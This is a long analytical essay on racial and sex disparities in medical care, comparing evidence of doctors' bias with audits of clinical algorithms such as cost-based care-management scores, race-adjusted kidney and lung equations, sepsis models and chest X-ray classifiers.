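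To find out whether the difference in scanning was justified, the researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict which visits were for strokes, using the patient's history, the codes recorded for the visit, and race. They included race to capture differences in risk between the groups that the other data did not show. Among patients at the same hospital with similar predicted risk, doctors still tested Black patients 24% less often. The researchers attribute about 65% of the racial gap in testing to unequal treatment by doctors.

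They also separated two ways doctors could go wrong. Doctors seemed to require a higher risk before testing a Black patient, and they judged Black patients' risk less precisely, with a spread of errors about 19% wider. In the researchers' model, giving both groups the same threshold would halve the gap in missed strokes. The researchers call the higher threshold racial prejudice, but they can't tell from the data why doctors applied it.

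The gap in missed strokes is 12 percentage points. Over 90% of it comes from differences in testing, and about 65% of the testing gap comes from unequal treatment. If that 65% also holds among patients who had strokes, doctors miss roughly seven more of every hundred strokes in Black patients than they would if they treated both groups alike.

The 65% estimate depends on the model. As in the heart-attack study, doctors saw signs that were missing from the model's data, such as a drooping face or slurred speech. Including race in the model accounts for average differences in risk, but strokes may also be harder to recognise at the bedside in one group. If so, even an unbiased doctor would test fewer of that group's patients at the same predicted risk, and the estimate would be too high. The study covers one disease in one state, and it would have miscounted missed strokes if patients died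 at home or went to a hospital in another state.

### Whether doctors behave the same way at the bedside

Much of the experimental evidence comes from invented patients. *Implicit bias in healthcare professionals* (FitzGerald and Hurst, 2017) reviewed 42 articles, 25 of which used vignettes. Schulman and colleagues defended the method by citing two studies in which doctors' assessments of written cases closely tracked their assessments of real patients with equivalent symptoms. But this doesn't show that vignettes measure bias accurately, because the two sets of ratings could still track each other closely if doctors rated every Black patient's pain one point lower in person but not on paper.

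Vignettes probably understate bias in some respects. Doctors in a study have time to think and know that someone will look at their answers. Hoffman's trainees each saw one Black and one White patient, so some may have guessed the study's purpose and adjusted their ratings. That could be why those with few false beliefs rated the Black patient's pain higher. A vignette also gives the doctor the patient's full story, so it can't show what happens when a hurried doctor never hears about some of the symptoms.

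Studies that use short case descriptions could also exaggerate doctors' bias. A short case contains few details, so race or sex stands out more than it would in a long examination. Researchers often choose borderline cases, where a small influence can change the decision, while many real decisions are clear-cut or follow a protocol. A real patient can also object, ask for a second opinion or come back the next day. Nobody knows which of these effects is larger, and it probably varies by decision.

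### The size of the human baseline

When doctors or trainees judged identical cases, the average gap between Black and White patients ranged from zero in the pain experiment to six percentage points in the catheterisation experiment, where Black women were 12 points behind everyone else. Gaps in real emergency pain treatment range from 7 to 17 points, but differences in hospitals, illness and patients' choices explain an unknown part of them. For missed strokes, the best estimate of the doctors' own contribution is about seven points, but the true figure could be much higher or lower.

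American patients almost certainly receive different care depending on their race and sex, and doctors' judgement probably causes part of the difference. The size of that part is uncertain even for the few decisions that researchers have studied closely, and nobody has measured it for most of medicine.

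## Algorithms already used in hospitals

Algorithms in daily use are easier to audit than doctors, if researchers can get access to them. Hospitals used some of these tools on millions of people before anyone compared patients' scores with their later health.

### A score that predicted cost

The most influential audit is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which examined the commercial cost-based algorithm mentioned earlier. It used records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. By industry estimates, American health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. They use them to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments.

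The software forecast each patient's costs from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses and prescriptions but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients with the top 3% of scores for the programme. For everyone else above the 55th percentile, it sent the primary-care doctor background information and asked whether the patient would benefit.

At the automatic cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses can miss illnesses that doctors haven't diagnosed, so the researchers also looked at measurements. Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia than White patients with the same score. Clinical trials suggest that the difference in blood pressure alone would raise mortality by 7.6%.

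This can happen even when the cost forecasts are accurate. Suppose full treatment costs $3,000 a year for each chronic illness. One woman has three illnesses and gets all the care she needs, so she costs $9,000. Another has five, but she can't easily leave work for appointments and gets only 60% of the care she needs, so she also costs $9,000 (5 × $3,000 × 0.6). A perfect forecast gives both women the same score. If the hospital enrols everyone above $10,000, a patient with four illnesses and full care will get a nurse, and the woman with five won't.

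Black patients at the hospital also had lower costs for surgery and specialists than equally ill White patients, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers suggest other causes, such as problems with transport or work, patients' mistrust, and discrimination by doctors. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. Some of the bias in the score therefore probably came from interactions between doctors and patients.

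To measure how much the score disadvantaged Black patients, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the automatic cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A better score would not have achieved all of this, because the simulation used illnesses recorded during the year the score was meant to forecast, and those data would not have been available in advance. The researchers also trained three models on the hospital's data, changing only the label, and these give a more realistic idea of what was possible.

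| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs found in the top 3% | Share of active chronic illnesses found in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each model was best at predicting the outcome used as its label, and none was bad at predicting the other outcomes. A developer who compared only their accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one. But the choice of label almost doubled the share of places that went to Black patients.

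### Whether doctors corrected the score

Doctors had a chance to correct this, because they could see the records of the patients the software referred to them. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who actually entered the programme, 1.3% of the sample, with groups of the same size that they selected by other rules.

| How patients get a place | Black share | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
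|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| Random choice among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The paper concludes that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. This may overstate their effect, since actual enrolment did not differ significantly from a random draw in the reported test (P = 0.83). Enrolment also captured no more chronic illness than the random draw. A model trained to predict illness, choosing among patients with the same cost scores, would have captured nearly twice as much.

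Doctors only partly determined who enrolled, because eligibility also depended on the patient's clinic and insurance, whether the patient lived in a nursing home, and other factors missing from the data. The comparison also can't show whether the score was more biased than doctors' own judgement, because nobody recorded whom the doctors would have chosen without it. But it is evidence against the idea that a doctor's review is enough to make a biased score safe.

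### What happened to the score

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, the company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients nationwide and got the same result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced the cost label with an index combining predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the same training method and the same inputs, which left out race. The excess fell to 7,758 illnesses, a reduction of 84%.

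That result came from stored data. The paper describes continuing unpaid work with the company towards a future release, but it does not report a corrected version in use. There appears to be no published independent audit of a later version, so it is unknown how much patients gained from the discovery.

Nigam Shah of Stanford points out in Stanford HAI's *When Algorithmic Fairness Fixes Fail* (2020) that the algorithm predicted costs without bias, and that the unfairness came from using those predictions to decide who needed care. He is right about where the mistake lay, but that doesn't make it less serious. Tools across the industry were usually built to predict cost, and the Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used ones by how well they did so. Many hospitals could therefore have made the same mistake at once, using tools that had passed the standard test.

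### One man and two kidney equations

Race-adjusted formulas give different results for the same measurements depending on a patient's recorded race. At least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity, according to *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026). Most are short equations that anyone can read, so their assumptions about race are easy to see. The bias in the cost score was harder to see because the score did not use race.

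Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up when the kidneys fail. The result is the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), in millilitres per minute for a standard body size. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, a widely used equation from 2009 was

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black.

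The 2021 equation that replaced it is

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age.

The factor of 1.159 came from studies in which Black participants had, on average, better measured kidney function than other participants with the same creatinine level. A common explanation was that Black people have more muscle. The equation raised the estimate by 16% for every Black patient, regardless of how much muscle they had.

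Take a 55-year-old man at two levels of creatinine.

| Equation | Creatinine 3.5 | Creatinine 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, patient not recorded as Black | 18.5 | 56 |
| 2009, patient recorded as Black | 21.5 | 65 |
| 2021, any patient | 19.8 | 59 |

In the United States, patients not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their eGFR is 20 or lower. Under the old equation, a White man qualified at a creatinine of about 3.3, while a Black man did not qualify until his kidney function was worse, at a creatinine of 3.7. Under the new equation, both qualify at about 3.5. The change therefore lets Black patients start building up waiting time earlier and makes everyone else start slightly later.

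### What changed when race came out

In 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the American waiting list, banned race-adjusted estimates. In January 2023 it told hospitals to search old records for Black patients who would have qualified earlier under the new equation, and to credit them with the lost time. Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues evaluated the 2023 policy using data on 181,314 transplant candidates. HealthDay reported that 21,119 people had received a correction by June 2025, with a median credit of 1.7 years. A credit of that size could move a patient a long way up the list, since the usual wait for a kidney is three to five years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

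Lapid reported for Reuters that the policy led to an estimated 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates, with no significant change for other groups. Epocrates' *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients* (2026) describes the increase as short-term. A short-term increase is expected from a policy that compensates people already on the list, and it provides little evidence about the lasting effect of the new equation.

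Repairing past harm was harder than changing the formula. At the transplant centre described in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 109 of the 274 eligible Black patients received a correction. Another 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records, and nine had died. Patients who rarely saw a doctor before their kidneys failed would have few old test results to submit, so some of the people the health system had served worst probably benefited least from the remedy.

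Some Black patients also lose out when the estimate falls. A systematic review led by Shazia Siddique found that removing race appeared to reduce access to chemotherapy, reduce Black patients' eligibility for clinical trials and affect drug doses, Medical Xpress (2024) reported. If a trial requires an eGFR of at least 60, the man with a creatinine of 1.4 qualifies with the old equation's estimate of 65 but not with the new one's 59. Whether this harms him depends on the drug and on which estimate is more accurate. A lower dose may protect him from poisoning or leave his cancer undertreated.

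In *From Equation to Equity*, McGovern (2026) noted in October that adoption of race-free estimates remains uneven. In June, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations were still urging a nationwide switch to these estimates for decisions about medicines.

The transplant network also took race out of its score for donated kidneys in 2024. The old score rated kidneys from Black donors as likely to fail sooner, which made surgeons more inclined to turn them down. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile Index Rescoring* found that the share of Black donors' kidneys that surgeons used rose from 66.9% to 71.5% after the change, while the share for other donors rose from 70.1% to 72.1%.

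Yet in every quality band of the score, surgeons used a smaller share of Black donors' kidneys than before. Both results are correct because the new score moved many of these kidneys into better bands, where surgeons accept most kidneys. The number in the best band rose from 300 to 711. Someone who compared only kidneys with similar scores would have concluded that the reform had backfired. The figures don't show how long the additional kidneys lasted.

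Taking race out of a formula is different from taking it out of the records. Medicare stopped collecting some information on race and ethnicity in July 2025. As a result, thousands of dialysis centres could appear to have better or worse death rates without any change in their care, according to Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026). Khazanchi and colleagues, whose own evaluation depended on recorded race, warned that losing such data would also make it harder to monitor unequal access to transplants.

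### Lungs, hearts and births

Adjusting lung test results for race can help a group in one setting and harm it in another. A patient blows into a machine that measures how much air leaves the lungs in the first second, and a reference equation gives the amount expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. From 2005, the main American and European respiratory societies recommended equations that also set a lower expected amount for Black patients. Adibi and Sadatsafavi trace the idea to nineteenth-century claims of racial inferiority, but they also report that in 1978 American safety regulators required a race adjustment in tests of cotton workers so that employers would not reject healthy Black applicants.

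The societies now recommend a single race-averaged equation. This looks as if it avoids any assumption about race, but Adibi and Sadatsafavi show that it contains one. They measured how far the new equation moves the norm for Black adults towards the old norm for White adults:

φ = (new norm − old Black norm) / (old White norm − old Black norm).

For Black adults in a national survey, φ was about 0.62, so using the new equation amounts to assuming that about 62% of the gap in lung function comes from harmful conditions, such as pollution and dangerous work, and that the rest is harmless.

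Suppose the old equations expected 4.0 litres from a White man and 3.4 from a Black man of the same age and height. The new equation expects about 3.77 from both (3.4 + 0.62 × 0.6). If each man breathes out 3.0 litres, the Black man's result falls from 88% of normal to 80%, and the White man's rises from 75% to 80%. The Black man is now more likely to get a diagnosis, disability pay or priority for a lung transplant, but also more likely to fail the medical for a firefighting job or be told his lungs are too weak for cancer surgery. Nobody knows the true value of φ, so we can't tell whether 80% is right for him.

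New equations for heart risk also leave out race. An older set, the pooled cohort equations, overestimates risk for East Asian patients, and Shah told Stanford HAI that clinicians often adjust by using a different cut-off for prescribing statins. Doctors seem to correct this formula because they know that it overestimates risk, whereas they didn't know about the error in the cost score or its direction.

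Including race in a model can make its risk estimates more accurate without changing many decisions. AJMC reported on a study of models for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. The models that used race were better calibrated across groups, but they improved decisions less than expected. Most patients' estimates are far from the threshold at which a decision would change. If doctors offer a statin when estimated risk is above 7.5%, a patient whose estimate moves from 12% to 14% gets the same offer.

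There is less evidence on birth after a caesarean. A widely used calculator gave Black and Hispanic women a lower chance of a successful vaginal birth than otherwise similar White women, and the American obstetricians' society has since dropped race from it. Siddique told Penn LDI that most experts think the old calculator contributed to disparities, but that this belief is often based on modelling and extrapolation. The calculator's predictions could also have been self-fulfilling if women chose another caesarean because of a low score.

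By November 2026 a growing number of specialties and institutions had moved away from race-based tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). But as of May, two professional societies had kept race in their calculators, one for chest surgery and one for fractures caused by osteoporosis. They judged that removing it would reduce accuracy too much, and that the loss would be unfair to underserved patients.

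### When race makes up for worse records

Another argument for keeping race in some models doesn't depend on any biological difference. Obra, Singh and colleagues (2025) note in *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development* that a race adjustment may correct for data that are less complete for one group. For example, patients whose relatives had little access to doctors may not know their family history of illness.

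Suppose there are 1,000 White and 1,000 Black patients. In each group, 200 have a parent who had a certain cancer, and 20% of those 200 will develop it themselves, compared with 5% of the other 800. All 200 White patients with this family history have it in their records, but only 100 of the 200 Black patients do. This leaves the following patients with no recorded family history.

| Patients with no recorded family history | Number | Number who will develop the cancer | True risk |
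|---|---|---|---|
| White | 800 | 40 | 5.0% |
| Black | 900 | 60 | 6.7% |
| Both groups together | 1,700 | 100 | 5.9% |

A model without race gives all 1,700 patients a risk of 5.9%, which is too high for the White patients and too low for the Black patients. If the hospital offers screening only to patients with a risk above 6%, none of them will get it. With a model that includes race, the hospital would offer screening to the 900 Black patients and catch the disease in people the incomplete records had missed.

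Even with a race adjustment, the model would treat the 100 Black patients with an affected parent exactly like the 800 without one. Asking better questions about family history would help more than any adjustment. Siddique also calls race an imprecise stand-in and recommends replacing it with more precise variables where possible. Until those variables are collected, removing race can make a model less fair. The case for removing it was stronger in kidney care, where the adjustment made it harder for Black patients to get a treatment they needed.

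### How developers build the tools

Race appears in only 13 of the 690 clinical decision instruments that Obra and colleagues reviewed. These instruments are the scores and checklists on MDCalc, a website many clinicians use. Most are simple, with a median of five inputs. Obra and colleagues also looked for other places where bias could enter, including who took part in the studies. In the studies that reported this, 73% of participants were White and 55% were male. The median study had 853 patients, and the smallest had five.

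Follow-up is a less obvious possible source of bias. For 177 instruments, researchers had to find out what happened to patients after their first visit, and for 70 of those they had to contact at least some patients directly. The developers of the Canadian CT Head Rule, which helps doctors decide whether a head injury needs a scan, excluded people they couldn't reach. Patients without a steady address or phone are more likely to drop out of such a study, so the rule may work less well for them.

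Obra and colleagues did not test whether any instrument was less accurate for a particular group, and they describe what they found only as potential bias. A rule developed mostly in White men can work equally well in Black women if the disease behaves the same way in both. The review gives good reasons to check these tools, but it can't show how many would fail.

### Models that learn from doctors' suspicion

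Larger models can pick up information that no developer meant to include. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture or a test for lactate, which rises when the body is short of oxygen. The order appears in the record before the result does. A model trained on such records can learn that patients with an order are often ill and raise their scores, in which case its warning repeats a suspicion the doctor already has.

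*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that models can use clinicians' judgement as a shortcut to their predictions. Researchers tested an early sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems. Its AUC was 0.62 when they counted every prediction made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they counted only predictions made before the first sign that staff were planning treatment, the AUC was 0.47, no better than chance. In a separate study of about 42.9 million hospital stays, models that saw only administrative data and the care team's activity, without laboratory results, vital signs or notes, came close to the published accuracy of models with full records.

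The drop from 0.62 to 0.47 doesn't measure exactly how much the model's performance depended on doctors, because excluding later predictions also changes the mix of patients. Not every model has this weakness. An updated version of Epic's model had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 at different hospitals, and 0.80 to 0.90 when researchers counted only predictions made before the first relevant test or antibiotic order.

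None of these results compares racial groups, but the mechanism could make a model reproduce a disparity in doctors' decisions. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups have sepsis, and doctors order an early lactate test for 80 in one group and 70 in the other. The model flags 90% of the patients with an order and 30% of those without.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors already suspect sepsis | 80 | 70 |
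| Model flags, in total | 78 | 72 |
| Model flags among patients whom doctors had missed | 6 | 9 |
| Doctors or model notice | 86 | 79 |

The model misses more patients in the second group, entirely because doctors suspected fewer of them. Its overall detection rate greatly overstates its usefulness, since it finds only 15 patients whom doctors had missed. Using it still narrows the gap from ten patients to seven, provided that doctors keep acting on their own suspicions. If they start to treat a low score as reassurance, they could miss patients they would otherwise have caught, and those patients would more often come from the second group.

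If a model needs a test result as an input, doctors' suspicion also determines which patients it can score. Its accuracy among patients who have the result may not carry over to everyone else, according to *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (2026). *Selection and Collider Restriction Bias Due to Predictor Availability in Prognostic Models* (2026) adds that the usual guidance on building such models assumes that the necessary measurements will be available. If doctors test one group less readily, the model will have the least reliable information about the members of that group whom doctors overlooked.

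### How often researchers measured what happened to patients

*Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health and Healthcare* (Tipton, Leas and Flores, 2023), a review for the American government, found 17 studies of how 18 algorithms affected racial disparities in care. Thirteen algorithms continued or worsened disparities, four reduced them and one had no effect. Fourteen of the 18 did not use race, so leaving it out does not guarantee fairness.

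The count of 13 against four doesn't show that algorithms are worse than doctors. It groups tools that leave an existing gap unchanged with tools that widen it. Researchers may also be more likely to study algorithms they already suspect of bias. Of the 17 studies, 12 were modelling exercises, most of which ran an algorithm on old records to see what it would have recommended.

Modelling can still reveal dangers. Three of the studies examined scores that rate how ill a patient is. Some proposals would have used these scores to ration intensive care in a crisis. At the same predicted risk of death, Black patients were less likely to die than White patients. A hospital that gave priority to patients with the best predicted chances would therefore have placed some Black patients too far down the list. Another study tested software that searches medical notes for signs of opioid misuse. It missed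 32% of the Black patients who needed help and 17% of the White ones.

A later version of the review, *The Impact of Health Care Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities* (2024), included 63 studies, some of which tested ways of reducing bias. Fifty-one were modelling studies, five compared patients before and after a change, and only one was a randomised trial. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* (2026) still found few studies that directly measured whether a disparity had shrunk.

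The government review included three before-and-after studies of algorithms, and none found that a disparity had grown. The clearest result was for lung transplants. Before donated lungs were allocated by a national score, 43.8% of Black patients and 30.8% of White patients died or became too ill for surgery within three years of joining the waiting list. Afterwards the figures were 14.0% and 13.3%, so the gap shrank from 13 percentage points to less than one. But the score mostly replaced a queue ordered by waiting time, so the result doesn't show that it was fairer than doctors' judgement. Other improvements in care during those years could also have helped.

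After the system for allocating kidneys was revised, the gap between Black and White patients in joining the waiting list narrowed but did not close. In the remaining study, hospitals introduced the HEART Pathway, a checklist for chest pain that uses the patient's history, electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and troponin. Emergency departments then sent more patients home early, both White and non-White. Among patients the checklist rated low-risk, rates of death and heart attack over the next 30 days did not differ significantly between White and non-White patients. Of the three studies, this one comes closest to comparing an algorithm with doctors' unaided decisions, but the reviewers rated its risk of bias as high.

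## Chest X-rays read by models and by radiologists

Chest X-rays are better suited to a direct comparison of doctors and models than most medical decisions, because both can read the same image and other specialists can then judge their answers. The strongest evidence that a model can be more biased than doctors comes from studies of these X-rays.

An earlier study warned of bias in such models without making that comparison. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained neural networks on three public collections totalling 707,626 X-rays. They counted how often the networks labelled a patient with a recorded disease "no finding", meaning healthy. In a collection from Boston, this happened more often to women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and people on Medicaid, the public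 insurance for Americans on low incomes. In one of the other collections, it happened most often to men and people over 80, although there were few X-rays of people that old.

The researchers warned that such networks could amplify doctors' bias. But the study treated the findings that software had extracted from radiologists' reports as the correct answers, so it could not measure the radiologists' errors.

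### CheXzero and three radiologists

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, compared a model with radiologists. The model, CheXzero, learned from Boston X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, without a list of diagnoses to predict. To test for pneumonia, a user supplies two sentences, "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia", and the model calculates which fits the image better.

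The main test used 666 X-rays from Stanford, each read by eight radiologists. The majority opinion of five was treated as the correct reading, and the other three served as the human benchmark, according to AuntMinnie's *Stanford launches huge dataset of chest x-rays for AI*.

CheXzero did as well as the radiologists or better on three findings, with an AUC of 0.94 for fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) and 0.92 both for cloudy areas in the lungs and for a widened shadow around the heart. Yet for all three, the gaps in underdiagnosis between men and women, old and young, and White and Black patients were larger for the model than for the radiologists. The difference between the model's gap and the radiologists' was largest when the researchers compared White men with Black women. The model also showed more bias than the radiologists on 5,323 X-rays from Vietnam, where hospitals had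 recorded sex and age but not race.

This test meets several conditions for a fair comparison, since the model and the three benchmark radiologists did the same task on the same patients and neither supplied the reference labels. But the labels came from a majority vote of other radiologists. If most radiologists overlook a faint sign in one group of patients, those patients will be labelled healthy and the benchmark radiologists will seem unbiased.

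Averaging the three radiologists' results may also have made their gaps between patient groups look smaller. Suppose one radiologist missed disease more often in one group than in another by 12 points, the second had no gap, and the third had a gap of 9 points in the opposite direction. The average gap would be one point, but usually only one radiologist reads a patient's X-ray. In the preprint of the same study, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) wrote that the radiologists showed biases of their own.

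CheXzero was also tested on images from a hospital outside its training data. In a separate comparison, a conventional network trained on labelled diagnoses had larger gaps than CheXzero in the Boston data but generally smaller ones elsewhere. A different model might therefore have had gaps closer to those of the radiologists at Stanford.

### About 36 X-rays of Black patients

Yang and colleagues do not report how many of the 666 X-rays came from Black patients. In the full Stanford collection, 5.4% did (11,999 of 223,458). At the same rate, the test would include about 36 such images.

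Only patients who have a disease count towards the false-negative rate, so the number of relevant images is smaller still. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, used a large sample from the same collection, in which 33% of Black patients' X-rays showed pleural effusion. At that rate, the test had about 12 X-rays of Black patients with effusion, perhaps six of them of women. One more missed effusion would raise the false-negative rate by 8 percentage points for Black patients and by 17 for Black women.

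The reported significance tests suggest much stronger evidence than a few dozen patients can provide. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were really none. For the widened heart shadow, it was about 10⁻⁹² for the racial gap and 10⁻²⁰⁶ for the gap between White men and Black women.

The explanation probably lies in what the researchers counted as data points. They used a rank-sum test, which checks whether the values in one list tend to be higher than those in another. But the model and the average radiologist each have only one gap between Black and White patients, so the researchers would have needed many versions of each gap to make the lists. The paper doesn't state what the lists contained, but the likeliest candidates are the gaps the researchers calculated on 1,000 bootstrap resamples, which are artificial datasets made by drawing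 images at random from the original 666, with repeats.

If so, the p-values mostly reflect how many resamples were drawn. Suppose the model's gap is larger than the radiologists' in 90% of all pairings of a model resample with a radiologist resample. For the same set of patients, the p-value is about 0.001 with ten resamples on each side, about 10⁻²² with 100, and about 10⁻²¹⁰ with 1,000.

By the same arithmetic in reverse, the reported p-values would mean that the model's gap between White men and Black women is larger than the radiologists' in about 90% of pairings, and that its gap by race alone is larger in about 76%. The usual standard of significance corresponds to roughly 95%. Comparing the model and the radiologists on the same resamples could give a stronger result, but the published p-values don't provide that comparison.

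Other margins of error in the paper also look too small. On Spanish X-rays, the model's miss rates for multiple lung nodules differed by 24.1 percentage points between women and men, with a stated range of 22.5 to 26.0. Only 102 images showed that finding, so the range should extend at least ten points either way.

The result for race is therefore suggestive but weak. The results for sex and age deserve more confidence because they are based on many more patients, though the p-values make all three results look stronger than they are.

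### One threshold for two groups

A model can miss disease more often in one group than in another even when it distinguishes patients with the disease from those without it equally well in both. Suppose a model gives higher scores to X-rays that look more diseased. In group A, scores average 0 for patients without the disease and 2 for patients with it, and each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Group B's scores follow the same curves, shifted down by half a point. The hospital counts any score above 1 as positive.

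| | Group A, threshold 1 | Group B, threshold 1 | Group B, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score without the finding | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average score with the finding | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Sensitivity (share of ill patients detected) | 84% | 69% | 84% |
| False-positive rate | 16% | 7% | 16% |

AUC depends only on the distance between the average scores of ill and healthy patients within a group, which is 2 in both groups. The AUC is therefore Φ(2/√2) = 0.92 in each, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Sensitivity depends on where the threshold falls, so it is Φ(2 − 1) = 84% in group A and Φ(1.5 − 1) = 69% in group B. With one threshold for both groups, the hospital misses almost twice as large a share of ill patients in group B as in group A, and it also raises fewer false alarms about group B's healthy patients.

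Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the groups their networks most often misclassified as healthy were also the groups least often misclassified as ill. They correctly concluded that the networks were selectively underdiagnosing these groups, not just making more errors of every kind. But a simple shift in scores would be enough to produce this pattern.

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* to find out how common such shifts are. They took nine publicly available networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, and trained 13 simple classifiers for each network, one per finding. Each model had a single threshold, set to detect 80% of positive cases in a validation sample. Two of the hospitals, in Boston and at Stanford, had recorded patients' race.

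| | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant race difference in AUC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Typical (median) race difference in AUC | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Difference in AUC expected by chance | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| Models with a significant race difference in false-positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Typical race difference in false-positive rate | 12 points | 6 points |
| Difference in false-positive rate expected by chance | 4 points | 3 points |

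Each difference is between the highest and lowest of three or four racial groups, so it would be above zero by chance even if the models treated all groups alike. The researchers allowed for this by resampling patients together with all of their X-rays. They also shuffled race at random among patients, which removed any real link between race and the models' errors. About half of the tests on false-positive rates were still significant when they counted every image as independent, compared with 5% when they used patients as the unit.

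These results fit the threshold example. At Stanford, Black patients had the lowest false-positive rate in 68 models and the lowest sensitivity in 69. In Boston, Hispanic patients most often had the lowest rates on both measures. Among Boston patients under 40, the typical model detected the finding in 50% of positive X-rays from Hispanic patients and 70% of those from White patients. Its false-positive rate was 13% for Hispanic patients and 28% for White patients.

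These results don't prove that the models rank all groups' X-rays equally well. In Boston, a difference in AUC had to be about 0.08 to reach significance for a typical model, so a moderate real difference could have gone unnoticed. No race difference in sensitivity was significant within either hospital, but fewer X-rays show a given disease than lack it, which makes missed disease harder to compare than false alarms.

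This study did not include CheXzero. But Yang and colleagues measured CheXzero's gaps at a single threshold, so a shift of this kind could account for some or all of the amount by which they exceeded the radiologists' gaps.

### Disease rates and disputed labels

Real differences in disease could cause the shift. Suppose a model can tell from an image, directly or through clues such as age, that a patient belongs to a group with disease rate p, and uses this correctly. On the scale of the example, the group's scores move by half the difference between groups in ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of disease. In the Boston collection, 4.0% of White patients' X-rays and 1.8% of Black patients' are labeled as showing a collapsed lung, according to *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022). That difference alone would lower Black patients' scores by 0.41, close to the half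 point in the example. The model would be well calibrated but would still miss a larger share of the Black patients who have a collapsed lung than of the White patients who do.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) objected to the 2021 study in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*. In the Stanford collection, 7% to 9% of X-rays from women over 40 had no finding, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% for women under 40. The researchers argued that a single threshold should be expected to give unequal error rates for groups this different.

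Glocker and colleagues tested this with a network of the same type. In Boston, it wrongly cleared 25% of Black patients with a disease and 19% of White patients with one. It also correctly cleared a larger share of healthy Black patients than of healthy White patients. They then drew new test samples with equal numbers from each racial group and similar ages and disease rates across the groups.

| Error | Hospital | Black and White patients, original sample | Black and White patients, adjusted sample |
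|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients whom the model called healthy | Boston | 25% and 19% | 21% and 20% |
| Ill patients whom the model called healthy | Stanford | 23% and 20% | 20% and 20% |
| Pleural effusions missed | Boston | 21% and 16% | 20% and 15% |
| Pleural effusions missed | Stanford | 29% and 23% | 28% and 22% |

Differences in age and disease therefore account for most of the gap in "no finding", but for almost none of the gap in missed effusions. A network trained at one hospital and tested at the other showed much the same gaps as one trained at the hospital where it was tested. The gaps are therefore unlikely to come from a quirk in one hospital's records, though both hospitals could share the same bias.

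Explaining why the gap exists does not justify it. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that even if a model misses a disease more often in Black patients because it is rarer among them, the patients whose disease it misses are still worse off.

The labels may also be unreliable. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that when researchers checked the software that extracts them from reports against radiologists, it scored only 0.76 out of 1 for "no finding". They add that if radiologists overlook disease in Black patients, a model that repeats the mistake will look fair, while a fair model will detect the disease and be marked wrong.

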